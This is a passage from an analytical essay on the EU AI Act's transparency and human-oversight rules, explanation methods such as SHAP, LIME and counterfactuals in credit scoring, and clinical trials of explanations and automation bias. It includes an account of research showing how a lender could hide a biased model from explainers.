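Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether a sheet like this, without any explanation function, would satisfy Article 13. Panigutti and colleagues argued in 2023, based on the draft Act, that the law relies on documentation and human oversight, and neither requires explainable AI techniques nor bans black-box systems. Their example was exam-monitoring software that uses no such techniques. Gyevnar and colleagues, whose 2023 paper Hummel and colleagues summarise, also regard the transparency requirements as broad and warn against treating them as engineering instructions. They think explanation methods contribute to transparency but don't provide it on their own.

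Much in the wording supports this system-level reading. "Sufficiently" and "appropriate type and degree" leave room for different solutions, and nearly everything on the list describes the system as a whole. The legislators addressed explanations of individual decisions separately, in Article 86. The drafting history also supports this reading. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that providers use all available technical means to make outputs interpretable, so that users could explain decisions to the people affected, but the final Article 13 contains no such passage.

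In 2022, Sovrano and colleagues read the draft more strictly, as setting minimum requirements of explainability for high-risk systems, including technical explanations, and they looked for ways to measure whether an explanation meets them. Supporters of this single-output reading can point out that paragraph 1 refers to interpreting "a system's output", not to understanding the system, and that item (b)(iv) uses the word "explain". They can also argue from the Act's overall purpose. Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation of the decision from the bank, and that right would mean little if the provider could withhold what the bank needs to explain it.

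The stricter reading is weakest on the word "interpret." A doctor interprets a blood value by comparing it with a reference range, without knowing how the laboratory's machine produced it, and a credit officer can similarly interpret a score using a table of default rates. Buttaboni and Floridi (2026) treat interpretability and explainability as separate but interdependent layers. If the Act's drafters made the same distinction, paragraph 1 requires outputs that a deployer can interpret, and only item (b)(iv), which is conditional, covers explanations.

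The system-level reading is therefore the better general rule, but it can't hold for every system, because paragraph 1 ties transparency to what the deployer has to do. Hummel and colleagues added explanation methods to a system that predicts how much longer patients will need intensive care, to overcome clinicians' lack of acceptance and trust. When the unit is full, a coordinator uses the predictions to help decide who can move to another ward. Suppose the system predicts two more days for a patient who developed an infection that morning. The coordinator can't learn from an average error rate whether the prediction takes the infection into account, but might learn it from a list of the inputs behind the prediction. A court could reasonably hold that Article 13 requires similar explanations wherever a deployer has to judge single cases against information that the system may lack.

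### How a technical standard would settle the question

Most providers will probably never argue this point in court, because they can follow a harmonised standard instead. The European Commission confirmed, in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, that it had requested standards for Articles 10 to 15, among others, which includes Article 13. If the transparency standard requires only documentation, providers can in practice adopt the system-level reading. If it requires an explanation with every output, they will either build one or have to show compliance by other means.

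The standard is a European draft, prEN 18229-2, which CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are developing in a joint committee called JTC 21. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, it contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on transparency for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market. This scope doesn't settle whether individual outputs need explaining.

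The draft transparency standard has fallen behind related ones. In March 2026, transparency still shared a document with human oversight, according to the Serbian standards institute's *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2026), but the two now have separate parts. The part on logging went out for comments on 28 May (CEN, *prEN 18229-1*), and the German comment period for human oversight ended on 7 October, according to the German standards body's *AI trustworthiness framework* (DIN, 2026). DIN's project page for the transparency part, which has the same title, lists a draft edition for January 2027. DIN released the human oversight draft about a month before its edition date and allowed two months for comments. On the same schedule, comments on transparency would close in February 2027. That would leave about ten months for revision, approval, the Commission's assessment and citation before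 the duties apply to credit scoring in December 2027.

One transparency standard, ISO/IEC 12792, already exists. It is an international taxonomy of the information that people may need about an AI system, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it as a European standard in November 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) defines each piece of information, called an information element, and describes its relevance to the aims of different stakeholders. It applies to any organisation and any use of AI. Its main benefit for the bank and the software company would be a common vocabulary. They could agree in a contract on which elements the company will supply and avoid a dispute over what "known limitations" means. But the standard doesn't set how much information the bank must receive. It also doesn't give a presumption of conformity, since the only harmonised standard that the European Parliament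 lists as published is the one on quality management.

Guidance from the European Commission could fill the gap in the meantime. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission announced guidelines for 2026 on the high-risk requirements and separate guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers. Either set could address Article 13 directly. By early December the Commission had issued drafts on classification and consulted on a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers must carry out, but it had apparently published no draft of either set. The guidelines wouldn't bind the courts, although national authorities would probably follow them.

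### Who writes the standard

The Commission can reject a finished standard, but it considers that it has no power to interfere with the technical content if the standard follows the required procedure and matches the law. It told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials follow JTC 21's work as observers. They don't vote or draft. The committee's members will therefore decide in the first instance how much a provider has to explain.

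Research by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55 percent of the committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies and 9 percent represented civil society (Euronews, 2025). Company representatives won't necessarily favour a lenient transparency standard, since companies also buy AI systems, and a buyer such as a bank would benefit from a demanding standard. It therefore matters whom each expert represents, but outsiders can't easily find out. When the campaign group asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and the minutes of one working group, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly.

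Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the affiliations, minutes and working documents made public and consultants to name their clients. On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case without finding maladministration. According to the decision summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), Anjinho accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more open procedures and made a series of suggestions. The headline of the press release two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), sounds firmer. The Ombudsman can't compel the Commission to act,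 and the Commission has limited influence over the standards bodies' procedures.

### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is more specific about explanation than Article 13. It classes loan screening as a "high-impact" use of AI. Under Article 34 of the Korean act, a business that offers a high-impact system must prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the final result and the main criteria behind it, and for giving an overview of the training data. This covers individual outputs, which Article 13 doesn't expressly do. But the duty applies only as far as explanation is technically feasible, so a company with a very opaque model may have to explain less than one with a simple table of points. Under the GDPR, by contrast, the CJEU has held that complexity doesn't excuse a company from giving an explanation.

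Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required deployers to give people the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including how far and in what way the AI system contributed. In 2026 the legislature replaced it with SB 26-189, which broadly combines documentation for deployers with a plain-language notice to the person about the part an automated system played in the decision. The notice resembles Article 86 more than Article 13, and its description of the system's part in a refusal need not include the criteria that Korean law requires.

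## A credit decision explained by feature weights and counterfactuals

If the software company promises to show the bank which inputs lowered a score most, its program has to identify them. The standard methods feed the model altered inputs and compare the results, and most of them can work without access to the model's internals.

Suppose a lender approves a loan only if the applicant earns at least €30,000 a year and has been in the same job for at least two years. It refuses an applicant who earns €25,000 and has been in the job for one year. The applicant fails both conditions, so meeting only one of them would not change the result.

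### Shapley values and their baseline

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted the idea to machine learning. Their method, SHAP, gives each input an importance value for a single prediction.

The calculation starts from a baseline, which is either one reference person or a whole reference dataset. It replaces the baseline's values with the applicant's, one input after another, and records how much each replacement changes the output. Because the order can matter, it averages over all possible orders. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the formula, in which the sum runs over every set *J* of inputs that leaves out input *j*:

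φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

Here *d* is the number of inputs, and *v(J)* is the model's average output when the inputs in *J* have the applicant's values and all others have the baseline's. The factor with the factorials is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *J* come before *j*. With two inputs, this share is always ½.

Take a baseline person with €40,000 and five years in the job, and count approval as 1 and refusal as 0.

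| Inputs with the applicant's values | Income | Tenure | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €40,000 | 5 years | 1 |
| Income | €25,000 | 5 years | 0 |
| Tenure | €40,000 | 1 year | 0 |
| Both | €25,000 | 1 year | 0 |

The value for income is ½ × (0 − 1) + ½ × (0 − 0) = −½, and the same calculation gives −½ for tenure. The two values sum to −1, the difference between the applicant's refusal and the baseline person's approval.

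If the baseline person instead has €40,000 and one year in the job, the rule refuses them too, so *v* is 0 in all four rows and both Shapley values are zero. The rule and the applicant have not changed, but the explanation no longer gives any reason for the refusal.

Using a dataset as the baseline doesn't solve the problem. For anyone who fails both conditions, the size of each value then depends entirely on the people the lender chose for comparison. Each value is −*p*/2, where *p* is the share of people in the dataset whom the rule would approve. If *p* is 60 percent, income and tenure each get −0.3, whether the applicant earns €29,000 or nothing.

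With other models, the choice of reference can change which input appears most important. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) constructed a dataset with two groups and explained the same person's result twice, first using the person's own group as the reference and then the entire dataset. Almost all of the importance moved from one input to the other.

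### Local surrogate models

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs no baseline person. It creates many altered copies of the applicant by adding random noise to the inputs and asks the model for a result on each. It then fits a simple formula *g*, usually a weighted sum, to those results, giving more influence to copies that resemble the applicant. The fitted weights are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

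Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

where *f* is the model, π(x′) measures how close the copy x′ is to the applicant, and Ω(g) is a penalty for using many inputs.

The result depends on how much the copies differ from the applicant. If they differ by at most €3,000 in income and six months in tenure, the rule refuses every copy, and *g* gives both inputs a weight of zero. If they differ by up to €10,000 in income and three years in tenure, some copies pass both conditions, and both inputs get positive weights. From these weights, the applicant would learn that more income and a longer tenure help, but not that both are required.

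### Searching for the nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining automated decisions with counterfactuals. To find one, the lender searches for the altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired result and *d* measures the distance from the applicant's real data *x*. In practice the search raises λ step by step until the model's output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all inputs after dividing each by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that input usually varies between people. Otherwise a change of €1 in income would count as much as a change of one year in tenure.

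Suppose this deviation is €10,000 for income and two years for tenure. The nearest approved case then has an income of €30,000 and two years of tenure, at a distance of 5,000/10,000 + 1/2 = 1. No approved case is closer, because every approval requires at least these two changes. The lender would write, "With an income of €30,000 and two years in your job, you would have received the loan."

For most models, the closest counterfactual isn't obvious and depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. For one Black student with a grade average of 2.4 and an exam score of 28.5, they looked for the smallest change that would have led to an average prediction. With an unscaled distance, the grade average rose to 4.8, above the top of the usual four-point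 scale, and the exam score rose to 29.4. With their recommended distance, the grade average stayed at 2.4 and the exam score rose to 35.8. Both counterfactuals also changed the student's race to white.

A single method often produces many counterfactuals for the same applicant. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each person in German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. Wachter and colleagues regard this variety as an advantage, since an applicant who can't raise their income may be able to borrow less. The variety helps only if the applicant sees the alternatives. Practical software also uses shortcuts that find an approved case, which may not be the nearest. For the example applicant, a rough search might return €45,000 and four years.

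### What the applicant would do next

| Explanation | What the applicant learns | Likely next step | Result under the same rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, baseline €40,000 and 5 years | Income and tenure each count −½ | Waits a year and applies again | Refusal, since income is still €25,000 |
| Shapley values, baseline €40,000 and 1 year | Neither input counted | Looks for an error elsewhere or gives up | Refusal |
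| LIME, narrow spread | Neither input counted | Looks for an error elsewhere or gives up | Refusal |
| LIME, wide spread | More income and longer tenure both help | Improves whichever is easier | Refusal |
| Nearest counterfactual | €30,000 and 2 years would have been enough | Waits a year and earns €5,000 more | Approval |
| Counterfactual from a rough search | €45,000 and 4 years would have been enough | Waits three years or gives up | Approval, but far too late |

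All of these explanations are calculated correctly from the rule the lender actually used, but most still fail on sufficiency. The weights work better when only one condition fails. For an applicant with €25,000 and three years in the job, the first baseline gives income −1 and tenure 0, which is correct. The weights work less well when inputs matter in combination, and learning such combinations is a main reason for using a complex model.

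The nearest counterfactual works best here, but it helps more with a new application than with a complaint about the old one. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* calls the first aim recourse and the second contesting. The CJEU was concerned with contesting when it suggested that such information might be enough. It would be enough if the lender had mixed up two customers' files, because the applicant could prove that they already met both conditions. Recourse may also fail if the lender changes its model before the applicant meets the conditions.

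### Hiding a biased rule

So far the lender has been honest. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed what a dishonest one could do. Random noise turns real applicants into improbable ones, such as people with minus one year in a job, and a program can learn to tell the two apart. On German Credit, the researchers combined three parts:

- a biased model that decided only by gender
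- a harmless model that decided only by the size of the loan payments relative to income
- a detector that separated real applicants from the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP create

The combined model applied the biased rule to real applicants and the harmless rule to artificial ones. LIME and SHAP test a model mostly on artificial cases, so their explanations largely described the harmless rule. The version built to fool LIME made the same decision as the biased rule for every applicant in the test set, yet LIME ranked the harmless input first for 91 percent of them. In the version built to fool SHAP, importance shifted away from gender for 85 percent of applicants.

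The attack was tested on only about 100 people. The version built to fool SHAP agreed with the biased model on only 80 percent of them, so the lender would have discriminated less in order to hide the discrimination that remained. A model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so a supervisor has an advantage if they choose the explanation method after the lender has finalized its model.

A lender can get a convenient explanation without cheating, because it can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself, and each choice can change the explanation. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, in which everyone wants to understand the model, from adversarial ones, in which the person explaining it has an interest in preventing a challenge. A developer looking for faults is in a cooperative setting, while a bank explaining a refusal to a customer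 is in an adversarial one.

In their experiments, four methods explained the same model's prediction, and SHAP gave a large role to an input other than the one DiCE, another of the methods, ranked as most important. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) agreed on 94 percent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when the predictions matched. On a breast cancer dataset, SHAP explanations of a model with 96 percent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a model trained on random labels.

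Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, and that explanations after the fact are therefore unsuitable for adversarial settings. They are right about feature weights, but the conclusion is too sweeping for counterfactuals. A counterfactual such as "You would have received the loan with €30,000 and two years" is either true or false, and anyone who can query the model can check it. The bank may still pick whichever of many true counterfactuals suits it best, but it can't defend a false one by saying that explanations are ambiguous. A technical standard could narrow the bank's choice by fixing the method and the reference data in advance, although the bank would still choose the model.

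The argument about examiners is more persuasive. An examiner must be able to query the model to check whether an explanation matches it, and with that access may as well test the model directly. In the German Credit example, the examiner would submit pairs of realistic applications that differ only in gender. The detector would probably classify them as real, so the biased rule would apply and the decisions would differ by gender.

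### What an explanation rules out

An applicant may learn very little about a lender's model even from an honest and correct explanation. Günther and colleagues tested this mathematically in a paper last revised in November 2026. Suppose the applicant knows only that the model belongs to some class of functions, such as decision trees. Their own result rules out every function that would have produced a different one. The explanation is informative if it also rules out some pattern of decisions about other people that was still possible given that result.

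Let F₁ be the set of functions that match the applicant's result, and F₂ the set that match both the result and the explanation. The explanation is informative if there is a positive probability that, on a random sample of other people, the functions in F₂ can produce fewer combinations of results than those in F₁.

By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Such a tree can isolate any finite group of people in tiny regions of their own and treat them in any way, while the rest of the tree still produces the reported SHAP values. Counterfactuals from a rough search are uninformative for the same reason, since they fix the result at only one other point. Explanations for any finite number of applicants don't help either.

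SHAP values and even rough counterfactuals become informative once the applicant knows that the model is simple. If it is a decision tree with a known maximum depth, for example, they rule out some possible models. A nearest counterfactual is informative for complex models too, because it guarantees that nobody closer to the applicant than the counterfactual gets the opposite decision, but practical search programs don't provide that guarantee.

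In the example, the lender says that €30,000 and two years would have been enough. An applicant who later earns €31,000 would expect approval, but nothing in the letter guarantees approval if the model is a decision tree of unknown depth. If the lender adds that a higher income and a longer tenure never count against anyone, the applicant can rely on approval whenever both are above those values.

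These results cover only tabular data and only what an explanation can establish with certainty. A model trained on real repayment records is unlikely to refuse everyone who earns €31,000 and approve everyone who earns €30,000, so an explanation may still be good evidence without being proof. Günther and colleagues leave the question of probability to later research and accept that such explanations are useful for finding faults during development. The results suggest that it would help the bank if the supplier's instructions also stated how complex the model is and in which direction each input can affect the decision. The list in Article 13 doesn't expressly include either.

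### Showing that a decision was wrong

An applicant who wants to contest a refusal has to argue that it was mistaken. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) conclude in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the popular explanation methods cannot establish this.

The three researchers define a mistake by the lender's own standards. Let *p(x)* be the true probability that a person with data *x* repays, and let τ be the probability above which the lender is willing to lend. The lender decides correctly, given the data, if it approves exactly when *p(x)* > τ. But it has only an estimate of *p* and the data in its records, and either can be wrong.

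Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised the applicant's chances. The applicant may be right that this is absurd and that the model has learned something false, but this proves only that the model is wrong about somebody with similar data, not necessarily about this applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove corresponding results for counterfactuals and for Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which a model almost always gives the same result. Common sense can also mislead. For example, a very high income may go with irregular self-employment, which can be a fair reason for a lower score.

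They propose three kinds of evidence that could overturn a decision:

- **Conflicting models.** A lender could usually have trained many other models that perform equally well. If 60 of 100 such models refuse the applicant and 40 approve, a model picked at random from them has at least a 40 percent chance of being wrong about this person, whichever answer is correct.
- **Wrong data.** The applicant proves that the lender recorded something incorrectly and that the model would have approved the correct data.
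- **Missing evidence.** The applicant points to facts that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.

To use the second kind, applicants need to see their recorded data and try out corrections. *Beyond Explanation* proposes a similar right to test changed inputs, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* would also allow a limited number of such tests. If the example applicant had really been in the job for three years, they could enter the correct figure, see that they would still be refused, and avoid a pointless complaint about the wrong figure.

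Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR's right to contest, together with a recital that calls for measures to minimise errors, arguably already gives people access to all this. The CJEU has not gone that far. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that this access would burden lenders, who would have to train and check many models, open part of their system to queries and answer every new piece of evidence.

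Their proof is sound, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests because it deliberately sets discrimination aside. A counterfactual can be strong evidence of discrimination. The law student's counterfactual changed the student's race, which shows that the prediction depended on race, and that may be unlawful however accurate the prediction was. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. An applicant also doesn't need proof to ask for human intervention under the GDPR. An odd weight in a LIME explanation won't overturn a refusal, but it may be a good reason for an employee to look at the file again.

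### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, went further in 2019 and called on developers to stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable ones instead. She argued that explanations after the fact can be "misleading and often wrong", a phrase Günther and colleagues quote. An interpretable model is one that a person can follow directly, such as a short decision tree or a table of points. The lender in the example already has such a model and could send the applicant its rule in one sentence, and no other explanation of the refusal could be more faithful.

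The mathematical results strengthen Rudin's case. If feature weights are reliably informative only when the model is simple, a lender gains little by building a complex model and then explaining it with weights. The results also show that labeling a model "interpretable" doesn't guarantee that its weights are informative. SHAP remained uninformative even for models that just add up separate contributions from each input, as long as those contributions could be arbitrarily complicated.

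The main objection is the loss of accuracy. Lundberg and Lee motivated SHAP by observing that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. Rudin disputes that this is generally true of tabular data with meaningful inputs, the kind lenders mostly use. Experiments by Bordt and colleagues offer some incidental support for Rudin's view, since linear regression performed about as well as a random forest on both the diabetes and the breast cancer data. But those datasets cover only a few hundred patients each, and a difference too small to notice there could matter to a bank with a million borrowers. Górski reports that financial institutions often already choose simple algorithms because their staff can work with them, which suggests that many consider the loss acceptable.

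A bank can measure the cost of using the simple model by training both kinds of model on the same records and comparing the defaults. If the simple model let through five more defaults in every 10,000 loans, and the bank lost €10,000 on each, the cost would be €5 per loan. The bank could then weigh that against the cost of disputes and of checking explanations. This is more useful than a general claim about accuracy, because the answer depends on the lender's data and customers.

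An interpretable model can still be unfair. A rule that deducts points for certain postcodes is easy to read, but a reader may not realise that the postcodes stand in for ethnic origin. Wachter and colleagues cite a study in which models that relied mainly on inputs people considered fair became slightly more racist and less accurate. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this against a lender with something to hide. Publishing the rule also makes it easier for applicants to satisfy it, which is harmless if they find better-paid work but not if they only split a debt between two accounts.

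### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons, either with the refusal or when the applicant asks. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision, so the European disputes about what counts as automated don't arise.

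The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to relate to factors that the lender scored, and it states that giving more than four is unlikely to help. Under the commentary, a lender may select the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who narrowly passed or for all applicants. This is the same choice of baseline that changed the Shapley values, and American law leaves it to the lender.

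In the example, the notice would probably name "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", both on the regulation's sample form. This is more useful to the applicant than two Shapley values of zero, because they learn that both factors counted against them. But the lender doesn't have to disclose the thresholds or explain how a factor counted, so the applicant wouldn't know whether they need an income of €26,000 or €60,000. The European standard of explaining the procedure "actually applied" requires more.

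The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that enforces these rules against many lenders, applied them to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender may not use a model if its complexity prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that methods such as LIME and SHAP only approximate a model, and that lenders relying on them must be able to validate the approximation. In 2023 it warned lenders against picking the nearest reason on the sample form. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of particular purchases would probably have to give a more specific reason than "purchasing history".

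The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, together with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal removed its express statement that a lender must check its approximations, but left the Act and Regulation B unchanged, so lenders must still give specific reasons and applicants can still sue. A lender that takes its reasons from SHAP without testing them now faces less risk of action by the bureau, but a court could still find that the reasons in its notices were not the actual reasons for its decisions.

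## Clinicians shown explanations of a faulty model

A refused applicant looks at an explanation after the decision, but a doctor or credit officer who works with an AI system needs one before anyone acts on its output, to notice when the system is wrong. Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, relies on staff being able to notice such errors.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard, override or reverse it "in any particular situation". The system must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. The article mentions interpretation tools only as something to consider if available. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that, for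 AI in medical devices, the Commission will be able to limit requirements that medical device law already covers.

Automation bias can be strong even among specialists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

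### The experiment with biased models

An explanation might counter this bias by showing a doctor that the system reached its answer for a bad reason. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The study is old for this field, with data from 2022 and January 2023, but it is still one of the most direct tests of what Article 14 assumes, because the researchers built the errors into the models.

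Each clinician assessed descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. They assessed the first two patients without a model, to give a baseline, and the next six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. By random assignment, 231 clinicians saw only the predictions and 226 also saw explanations, which were heatmaps laid over the X-rays. For the ninth patient, they received advice from a hypothetical colleague, according to The Hospitalist.

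The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which rated patients aged 80 or older as highly likely to have pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age but presented it as a pneumonia detector. Its heatmap highlighted features such as low bone density and mostly left the lungs unmarked.

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from the 73.0% baseline, in points (95% confidence interval) |
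|---|---|---|
| Standard model, predictions only | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, predictions only | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, the heatmaps raised accuracy by 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study therefore doesn't rule out a benefit, but even a 7.2-point gain would have recovered less than two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased predictions. The Hospitalist reports that most of that loss came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have.

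The researchers had deliberately made the faults obvious and expected clinicians to notice them. The heatmaps were faithful enough to show that the model was using bones to diagnose a lung disease. The problem was probably intelligibility. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67 percent of participants didn't know that AI models can be systematically biased. Someone who doesn't know this may take a highlighted vertebra as a sign that the model has found something subtle. The researchers suggested that training, or explanations in words, might work better.

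The participants filled in a web survey, and their median age was only 34. Clinicians treating real patients might examine a heatmap more carefully, or have less time to look at it.

### How saliency maps work, and how to test them

These heatmaps are saliency maps, a form of feature attribution for images. The simplest kind takes the model's score *S* for a diagnosis and calculates the gradient ∂S/∂x for every pixel *x*, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a common variant, uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer, whose units respond to features larger than single pixels. Guided Backpropagation calculates gradients back to the pixels but sets negative ones to zero on the way.

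A saliency map can look convincing and still have little to do with the model. To detect this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and drew a new map after each step. A map that describes the network should change as the network loses what it has learned. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, stayed the same. The unchanged maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model.

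Some methods were harder to judge by eye, including one that multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness. For an image with two pixels, x = (0, 5), and the model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), which changes completely with new weights. The product is (0, 5w₂), so the dark pixel always gets zero and the bright one nearly always stands out. In the experiments, the outline of a bird remained visible in these maps after the researchers randomised several layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values changed.

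In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. If a map of a CT scan looked the same whether the network was trained on correct or shuffled diagnoses, it could not explain how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

Researchers still use the first test, for instance in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing it shows only that a map depends on the model's weights. The map may still highlight the wrong pixels, or highlight the right ones in a way that doctors misread. The test also requires access to the weights, so a hospital that buys a system must usually rely on the provider to run the test.

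### Trials since 2023

More recent evidence mostly supports Jabbour and colleagues. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles from different fields. Adding explanations to AI advice improved performance only slightly over AI advice alone, in comparisons covering 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be even smaller. The effect did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and sets of similar examples.

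*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, all with health professionals. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, clinicians were more likely to accept wrong recommendations when these came with an explanation. In two others, trust fell when the system explained wrong advice, which is the desired effect. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

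A study of 35 neurosurgeons measured the effect of a model's prediction separately from that of its explanation. The surgeons read brain scans with 82.5 percent accuracy unaided, 87.7 percent with the prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates the study as having a low risk of bias.

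*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which explanations did help. Seventy-six dermatologists each judged 16 images of moles and melanomas, first with the system's predictions alone and later with explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and harmless moles they classified correctly, rose from 79.9 to 82.7 percent. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The system named visual characteristics that dermatologists already use and marked where in the image it found them. It showed only the explanation with the highest confidence. An earlier version had also shown uncertain explanations, and the gain in that study was not significant.

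Part of the gain may come from seeing the same images twice, although Chanda and colleagues think doctors remember such images poorly. More importantly for Article 14, an average over all cases can rise because doctors follow correct advice more often, even if they catch no more errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also found a benefit, but all the advice in that study was correct, so it couldn't measure whether anyone would notice a mistake.

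The best evidence that explanations can help people catch errors comes from a study by Senoner and colleagues, described in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026). Radiologists who saw saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than radiologists who saw only the model's predictions. They followed the model more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong.

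Explanations in words, which Jabbour and colleagues had hoped might work better, can make people too ready to accept an AI system's advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used non-medical reasoning tasks, people who read a language model's explanations recovered from 16.2 percent of the AI system's errors, while those who saw the predicted probabilities recovered from 37.5 percent. The paper presents this difference as descriptive only. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations made almost no difference, as participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without them and 37.7 percent with them. In a dermatology study by Xu and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, summarised in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, laypeople gained accuracy largely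 by deferring to the AI and found language-model explanations especially persuasive.

One possible reason is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't assess its content, as a study cited in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) found. Whether this does harm depends on how much the staff trusted the system to begin with. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The paper contrasts them with 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice in a study by Küper and colleagues. A persuasive explanation might well improve the dermatologists' decisions and make the nurses' worse.

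### Performance or explanation

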